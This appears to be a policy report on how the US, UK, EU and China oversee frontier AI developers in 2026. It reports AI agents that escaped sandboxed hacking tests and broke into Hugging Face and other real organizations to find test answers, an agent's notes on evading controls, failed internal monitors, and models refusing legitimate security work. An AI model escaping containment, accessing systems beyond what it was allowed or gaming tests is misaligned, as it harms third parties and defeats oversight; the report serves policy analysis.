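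This case is the best evidence that private cooperation can give the government information it would not otherwise have. The companies reported an extremely sensitive discovery without a subpoena, and the NSA used their disclosures to urge everyone to upgrade. That counts against the idea that the threat of export controls had frightened developers into silence. But the flaw was in encryption used worldwide, so the companies could report it without admitting that a product was defective. A company that finds a serious jailbreak in its own best-selling model has much more to lose by telling the Commerce Department.

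### Is it good for officials to have this much discretion?

The best argument for informal pressure is speed. BIS can send a letter in an afternoon, while a new law can take years. In *Agency Threats* (2011), the legal scholar Tim Wu defended informal threats in fast-changing industries, where regulators know too little to write a good rule and might lock in a bad one. AI in 2026 fits that description well. An official who asks OpenAI to delay a launch by a few weeks can change the request the next morning if the tests look fine.

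Some problems also require secrecy. A public hearing on whether AI had found flaws in encryption would have shown foreign governments where to look. VandeHei praised the cryptography talks as "smart, proactive thinking," and the months of secrecy gave officials time to prepare upgrade instructions. Communication with the public went less well. Caputo and colleagues reported that a week of mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrency prices plunged.

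The objection about appeals is strongest for informal requests. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's designation because a judge could examine a signed decision, but OpenAI had no comparable order to challenge over GPT-5.6. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress speech they dislike, but a company would have to prove coercion and be willing to sue an agency it needs. HSF Kramer concluded from the Fable case that negotiation may work better than litigation. That is probably sound advice for each company, but if they all follow it, courts will rarely decide what officials may ask for.

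Customers and allies bear some of the burden, since they have to plan for losing access to an American model without notice. The senators' letter says that a company that OpenAI's models attacked in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in, because American models kept refusing to help. The senators feared that developers trying to satisfy an unpredictable government would make their models refuse too many requests.

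Even Anthropic agrees that the government needs some authority here. Rozenshtein noted that, days before the June letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment finds unacceptably dangerous, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." A modest version could let officials act at once but require them to give the company written reasons within a few days and apply the same test to any model with similar scores. The restriction could expire after a month unless a separate body renewed it, and sensitive details could stay classified.

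Outsiders currently cannot tell how many models the government has blocked or withdrawn. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models," but he did not name them. If the administration had rejected a Google model while SpaceX released one with the same abilities on schedule, Google's customers would have no way to find out why.

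## What do governments not see inside AI companies?

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on the same day, AI agents running inside the company gained administrator access to an internal service that they were supposed to use only for downloading software. Nothing suggests that the officials deciding who could use GPT-5.6, a finished model, knew what OpenAI's unfinished models were doing.

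Export controls apply when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner, and the government tests models shortly before their release. In between, a developer spends months training a model, testing it and deploying it internally for its own staff. Internal deployment can continue indefinitely without a release. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that internal models will usually be more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

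Some models never reach a government tester because their developer never plans to release them. According to OpenAI (2026), its agents broke into another company in July, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it did not plan to release. Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access to the model.

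### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It turned off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out attacks and ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Without being told to, the models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

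This table compares what OpenAI's staff knew with what the public knew. The dates come from OpenAI's account, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
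| June 27 | On-call staff traced an alert to the message board and let the test continue | Nothing |
| July 5–8 | The security team dealt with an outage the agents had caused, and hacking tests resumed | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Nothing about the break-in | Nothing |
| July 16 | What Hugging Face had published | An AI agent of unknown origin had hacked Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | An alert led staff to the agents, and then to the break-in | The same |
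| July 21 | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI's models were responsible |

Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. The company had told the FBI before OpenAI got in touch with Hugging Face, according to CTech. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until July 20, so it could not have told the FBI who was responsible before then. By July 23, about eight weeks after the first warning sign, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*).

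If an official had called the people in charge of OpenAI's July 5 response that week and asked whether any models were out of control, they could have honestly said no. They did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen agents using it in May.

Accounts still differ on how OpenAI found out. The company says its own security monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI recognized its agent's role only after reading Hugging Face's post of July 16. The company said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but would not identify them. An investigator with the power to demand OpenAI's logs could probably resolve this quickly.

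Outside researchers got access to some of the evidence. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on August 26, the day OpenAI released its technical report. OpenAI had asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warnings in May and June and the discovery on July 19, which are the best evidence of how well the company was managing the risk. OpenAI described those events fairly candidly, but outsiders have to rely on its account.

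In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions and asked for answers by October 1, Axios reported. A company can ignore a senator's letter but not a committee's subpoena. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas are also legally binding, but they are a way to get records after something has gone wrong.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the internet connection open, so the models did not need to escape. In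 the most serious case, a model accessed a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data.

The earliest incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23, found all three by the next day, notified the testing company and the affected organizations on July 27, and told the public on July 30. The two organizations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's account does not mention notifying any government agency.

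Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had also identified two alignment problems: the models had reasoned their way back to believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its view in public. But until it did, an official relying on its first account would have thought that fixing the test setup was most of the job.

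Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration error (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute also reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute, a government body, could report this because it was running the test.

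Nobody knows how many similar incidents remain undiscovered. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes two more that have since come to light: a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to European regulators. Anthropic found its cases because it searched for them, and a developer that never searches can truthfully say it has found none.

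### Did California's law apply?

SB 53, the California law that makes developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using at least 10^26 operations, according to McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. These companies send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

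It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the July break-in. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

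KQED reported that the law did not apply, partly because it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less certain, and their reading fits the law's text better, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. They consider the catastrophic risk requirement the hardest to meet, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. But they wrote in July, and in August OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about the possibility of losing control of AI, which makes it harder to argue that the risk had not increased.

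The state might not have learned much from an incident report anyway. A report has to include the date, the nature of the incident and whether a frontier model was involved, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). CalMatters (2025) reported that state officials may pass a report to the federal government, but that the public cannot obtain it through a records request and companies may redact trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing a report on these incidents in 2027.

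The summaries on internal use could be more valuable, because they are supposed to arrive before anything goes wrong. But the developer both assesses the risk and writes the summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the California and European laws, covers models deployed externally and "in some cases internally," so a prototype built only for research could easily fall outside it.

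### Could anyone have ordered or verified the pauses?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

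On September 20 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI later said the pause ended on October 1.

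Anthropic paused its hacking tests and some higher-risk training over the summer. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

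No federal agency had clear authority to order any of these pauses. Commerce could perhaps have disrupted a training run by barring a developer's foreign staff from handling the weights, but that would be a strange way to deal with an unsafe experiment. California's SB 53 requires reports but does not let the state halt a training run. In August, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Lieu's office.

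Verifying the pauses would also have been difficult. When a company stops a training run, it can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or run smaller experiments, so the data center may draw as much power as before, and satellite images of its cooling fans would show nothing unusual. An inspector would need records of every job on the cluster and a way to check that they were complete, such as comparing the recorded chip-hours with the number of chips. A delay to a run that hasn't started is even harder to verify, because the inspector would need to know the original schedule. The companies may well have done what they announced, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence than the announcements.

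Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Governments could help make it lawful and verifiable, since competitors that agree to hold back their products risk violating antitrust law, and none of them would let another inspect its computers.

### The rule on large training runs

For about a year, federal law gave officials some information about models in development. Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to collect information about industries that matter to national defense. Companies had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests.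 For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

Commerce began demanding this information in January 2024. That September, BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

A developer could work out in advance whether it would pass the threshold. Suppose it trained a model on 30,000 H100s for three months, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that speed:

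30,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 9.3 × 10^25

That is just under the limit, and another week or so would exceed it. Few companies could have afforded this in early 2024. On paper, SpaceX's Colossus 2 could now do the same computation in about two days.

Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. The threshold would have applied to the largest projects and spared universities and small companies. It would also have missed a model as capable as DeepSeek's V3, which used about a thirtieth of the threshold amount, even if an American company had trained it. Developers can also use distillation to make a smaller model much better. A fixed threshold therefore misses more of the dangerous models as training methods improve, and it covers more of the routine ones as chips get cheaper.

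OpenAI describes its July prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6, which very probably passed 10^26 operations. Under Biden's order, officials would probably have known that the prototype existed and how OpenAI was securing it, and they could have asked questions. But they would not have learned from a quarterly report in late May that agents were reaching the internet. SB 53 still uses the 10^26 threshold and counts operations from reinforcement learning and other later changes to a model toward the total.

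### Proposals for seeing more

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report incidents that are surprising, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or show that safeguards have failed, even if no one has been hurt. A company could send a short notice first and a full account once it had the problem under control. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, takes a similar approach. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of its four reporting triggers, including unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model, require no harm. The bill would also create a public registry of large frontier developers.

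Deciding which incidents are too minor to report is difficult. In its August review, Anthropic found that models had used flaws in its test environments without compromising any outside system. An agency that received a separate report on each flaw might overlook the next incident like the one involving Hugging Face. A quarterly count of such flaws would be enough, but companies should notify the agency immediately whenever a model reaches an outside system without permission.

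Regular reports on internal deployment would cover models that a company never releases. IAPS's policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also calls for rules on internal deployment. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring a company to report only what its risk assessments find gives it a reason to do fewer or less thorough assessments, so they propose minimum requirements for them. Similarly, heavy fines for the incidents Anthropic found in its old records would discourage other developers from checking their own.

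Cloud providers could check who their customers are and report unusually large training runs. The US Commerce Department proposed a version of this for foreign customers in January 2024 but had not adopted it when Biden left office. These checks would be most useful for detecting an unknown company that suddenly rented 30,000 chips. They would do little about the developers that worry governments now, because governments already know who they are and some of them own their data centers. A provider can also count the chips a customer uses but may not know what the customer's AI agents are doing.

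A more ambitious idea is to station government inspectors inside the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. Two inspectors at each of the six companies in the September accord would cost $6 million a year, assuming $500,000 per inspector. That is more than half of CAISI's budget but trivial for the industry.

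Inspectors at an AI company would need a lot of expertise. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the June 27 alert and decided that the test could continue, and an inspector who knew less about the system might have agreed. An inspector who talked to several teams could at least have connected the May observation with the June alert. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can insist on access because a nuclear plant needs a license to operate, whereas an AI company would have to invite inspectors in unless Congress passed a law requiring access.

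Employees can see things inside AI companies that governments cannot. Before OpenAI published its technical report, people familiar with the company told Reuters about an agent's notes on escaping OpenAI's controls. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the software service where the agents left their messages might not qualify, and a contractor would not.

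### Cost, security and trade secrets

Reporting would take few resources compared with the safeguards it would describe. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would take about 5,000 hours a year across all affected companies. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The burden is a more serious objection to inspections and detailed audits, which would take up the time of the security staff a company needs most during an incident.

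Security is a stronger reason for companies to withhold information. A file describing how models had escaped from several companies, and which weaknesses remained, would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service. To reduce that risk, an agency could ask for less technical detail at first and read the most sensitive evidence at the company's offices. Companies also have legitimate secrets about how they train their models, but a regulator rarely needs those to learn that an agent broke into another company, when staff first noticed, and who decided to let the test continue.

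The delay that officials obtained for GPT-5.6, one of the models involved in the July incident, did not stop OpenAI from running it in its own tests, although an essay in Lawfare noted that export controls already work as a kill switch for frontier models. The essay argued that it would be a mistake to conclude from the incident simply that "we need regulation."

Confidentiality can also keep information from the officials who could use it. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws limit what a state can share from companies' assessments of internal use, even though the federal government would take the lead on a national security threat. For example, a state agency in Illinois could receive a report about an escaped model and not be allowed to share it with the NSA.

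## How do Britain, the European Union and China oversee frontier AI?

Britain has some of the most capable government testers of AI models in the world, but they have no legal power over the companies that build the models. The European Union has that power but only a small team to use it. China makes companies register AI services before offering them to the public, though it tests mostly for forbidden content. Comparing the three helps show which problems come from American choices and which any government would have.

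British and European officials are mostly trying to oversee companies whose engineers, chips and model weights are abroad, a problem their own laws cannot fix. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Britain, the EU and everyone else share the remaining 10%. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and France's Mistral is well behind the frontier.

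### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. In its first two years or so, UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology.

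Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft work voluntarily with UK AISI. Some of this work goes beyond testing finished models. In July 2026 the institute described trying to defeat the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI agents. These monitors are among the safeguards that failed to raise the alarm in time at OpenAI that summer. Researchers who score companies on their published documents cannot test them.

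Since June, UK AISI has also published much more than CAISI, its American counterpart. In September, for example, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on.

Despite its expertise, UK AISI has had the kind of accident it studies. The unauthorized actions that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took on the live internet happened during one of the institute's routine tests, and the agents targeted real people and organizations. On October 1 the institute described how it had tightened security and said it had more to do. Any government that wants to test more models, with fewer safeguards, will have to take the same risk.

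Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. If UK AISI found that a new model could shut down hospitals, it could tell the developer, warn British officials and publish its findings, but it could not delay the release.

### The Zero Energy tests

Testers measure hacking ability on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. UK AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

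The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's main adviser on cyber defense. Unlike The Last Ones, the hardest of these ranges, Zero Energy, has no route that the designers planted for the attacker to find. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design went through a security review and threat modeling, in which designers work out how an attacker might get in. A model therefore had to find a way in that the designers had missed.

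GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

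Twelve attempts are enough to rule out luck. If the model's true chance of success on this network were p, it would succeed 12 times in a row with probability:

p^12

This falls below 5% when p is less than about 78%. So GPT-6.2 Astra very probably beats Zero Energy at least three times out of four, though one network isn't enough to tell how it would do on others.

The test conditions favored the attacker because the testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. For a well-run company, the lack of a security team is probably the most important of these, since five hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed. The setup error matters less to the comparison between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol, if it had the same head start, still failed every time.

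With the safeguards off, the test is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with an ordinary OpenAI account, but a better guide to what someone could do with stolen weights or an equally capable model that anyone can download and modify. UK AISI found in July that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if the same lag holds, a downloadable equivalent would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI cautioned that its measurement does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

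OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the top level in its own safety framework, and UK AISI said its results supported that rating. The NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). This advice was useful and better founded than a warning based on the developer's word alone. But both models were already on sale when UK AISI published its results on December 1, and British officials had no say in their release.

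### Who gets to test first?

Britain's access to new American models also depends on Washington. On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Asked why, an American official said, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

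The White House had already become more involved in choosing who gets access to new models. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for which partners get early access to their hacking models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that participation is voluntary. The September request was also officially voluntary. But in June the Commerce Department had required a license before any foreigner, including British government testers, could use two of Anthropic's models.

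There is a reasonable case for letting the Americans test first. If a model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs federal networks, officials will want to fix those flaws before more people, including allies, get the model. But this could delay British testing, because Executive Order 14409 allows the US government up to 30 days with a model. If British testers can start only when the Americans have finished, the developer has to either delay its launch or release the model before Britain has finished. Testing at the same time would avoid this, and the two governments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in 2024.

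The White House soon reversed the decision and developers could again give Britain models before release, the Telegraph reported on October 11 (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). It is unclear how much testing Britain lost in between. Kelly (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, so the request may not explain both cases. The Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, but UK AISI says it expects to test other developers' models.

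Even a short interruption showed how weak Britain's position was. Its institute has more than eight times CAISI's annual budget, but it had no power to demand access to a model and would have had no legal remedy if the White House had kept the restriction in place.

### The European Union's rules for AI models

The EU can legally require companies to comply with its AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) since August 2025. A company that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

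The law adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk," which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The company must test such a model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law and in Biden's revoked order. A cluster of 30,000 H100s running at 40% of its top speed would reach it in about ten days. DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of that computation, but the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it.

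A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The deadline can fall while training is still under way, so the EU is legally entitled to some of the information that the US government gave up when Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule.

The Act's duties are broad, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet them. Its safety chapter covers four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and then, for each model, a report explaining why its risks are acceptable. They must generally bring in outside evaluators. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including the theft of a model's weights, whereas California's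 reporting rule would not cover most such thefts.

The first list of signatories had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and find its own way to show that it does. This arrangement is better for a regulator than the September 2026 accord in Washington, under which refusing to sign has no legal consequence.

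On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can make the company fix the model, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

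The EU has been relaxing other parts of the Act but has kept the duties on frontier models. Tanner and colleagues note that it postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by 16 months.

The European Union has few people to enforce its AI Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is roughly a third of the number of technical staff at UK AISI, and the unit also has to build cases that can survive in court. The power to appoint outside experts should help. UK AISI would be an obvious choice, but it depends on the goodwill of American developers and might not want to gather evidence against them.

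### Can the EU investigate an accident in a laboratory?

These powers face their first serious test over the incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

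Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the models had hit any organizations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Google may face similar questions. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a hacking test, partly by guessing credentials.

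The companies' best defense is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and both sets of incidents happened during tests. This defense is especially strong for the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is stronger for GPT-5.6, which also took part in the break-in, than for unreleased models, because OpenAI had begun releasing it in June. A company that sells a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing its dangers, and can hardly ignore what the model does in the company's own tests. Both companies also signed the code of practice, which has them assess risks during development, but the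 code is voluntary and cannot extend the reach of the law behind it.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation. The model was active on the live internet, but OpenAI had meant to keep its models inside a simulation. A court would have to decide whether a test still counts as a simulation after the model has left the simulated environment.

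The break-ins happened between April and July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them, so the companies could argue that it has no power to punish them for that period.

Based on the text alone, the companies seem to have the better case about the prototype, and the Commission seems to have a fair one about GPT-5.6. A broad reading of the exemption would be bad for oversight, because some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before release. It would also be odd to exempt a developer with enormous computing clusters for the same reason as a university laboratory. If the Commission loses, the EU could rewrite the exemption, but that would take years.

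The inquiry may be worthwhile even if it never leads to a fine. A company can be liable just for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, so the Commission may learn more about what happened at two American companies than the senators who wrote to OpenAI asking for voluntary answers.

### Registration in China

In China, companies need the government's approval before they launch a chatbot. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The process has three main steps:

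1. The company tests its own model and training data against a technical standard and writes up the results.
2. The CAC's provincial office reviews the application and tests the model itself.
3. The national CAC reviews the case and, if satisfied, adds the service to a public list.

The regulator had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024. Reviewers can require a company to change its model before registering it, so registration works much like a license.

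The standard, which the authorities issued in 2024 and later made a national standard, is unusually specific. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values," discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of ordinary ones. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

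These are clear numbers that an official can check, and the American accord has nothing comparable. But they measure only a model's output, so a model that is very good at breaking into networks could still get a perfect score. The 2024 standard directs developers to pay attention to longer-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with malware or biological weapons, but sets no test for them. A separate government-backed framework, updated in 2025, covers loss of control and weapons in more detail, but it is voluntary.

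CAISI's study of DeepSeek suggests that this process misses a lot. DeepSeek offers its chatbot to the Chinese public, so its models have to go through the process, yet R1-0528 answered nearly every malicious request when CAISI jailbroke it. The comparison is imperfect because CAISI attacked a downloaded copy, while the Chinese standard mostly uses direct questions. But relying mostly on direct questions is a weakness of the standard, because people who want help with a crime also try other methods.

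China's rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company that uses a model internally or offers it only to foreigners does not have to register it. Registering a chatbot also does little to control the underlying model's weights once anyone can download them. Chinese regulators may learn more than the rules require companies to disclose, because they can pressure companies privately. But the Cyberspace Administration of China does not publish its test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether its testers would recognize a dangerous hacking ability.

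China could close part of this gap fairly easily. It already has a checkpoint before release, so the CAC could add a cyber range to it by revising a standard. The United States has better hacking tests but no checkpoint where developers must take them.

### Chinese companies' safety commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments organized by an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models' limits and study frontier risks.

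This resembles the White House commitments of 2023 more than the Seoul commitments, because it sets no threshold at which a company has to stop. As with the White House commitments, outsiders can check very little of it. Z.ai also signed at Seoul and still had no safety framework in June 2026. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the best Chinese framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets warning levels and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and the commercial developers could have copied it.

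China has shown more interest in shaping international rules. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. That month, a Chinese government research academy invited organizations worldwide to pool their tests of AI models. Shared tests would help only if China contributed results for its own most capable models, and it has not regularly published such results.

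### How the four governments compare

Unlike the EU and China, the United States and Britain have no legal right to inspect a model. All four governments have poor information about models that companies use only internally. The ratings in this table are judgments, and the one for Chinese expertise is the least certain.

| Government | Information | Expertise | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
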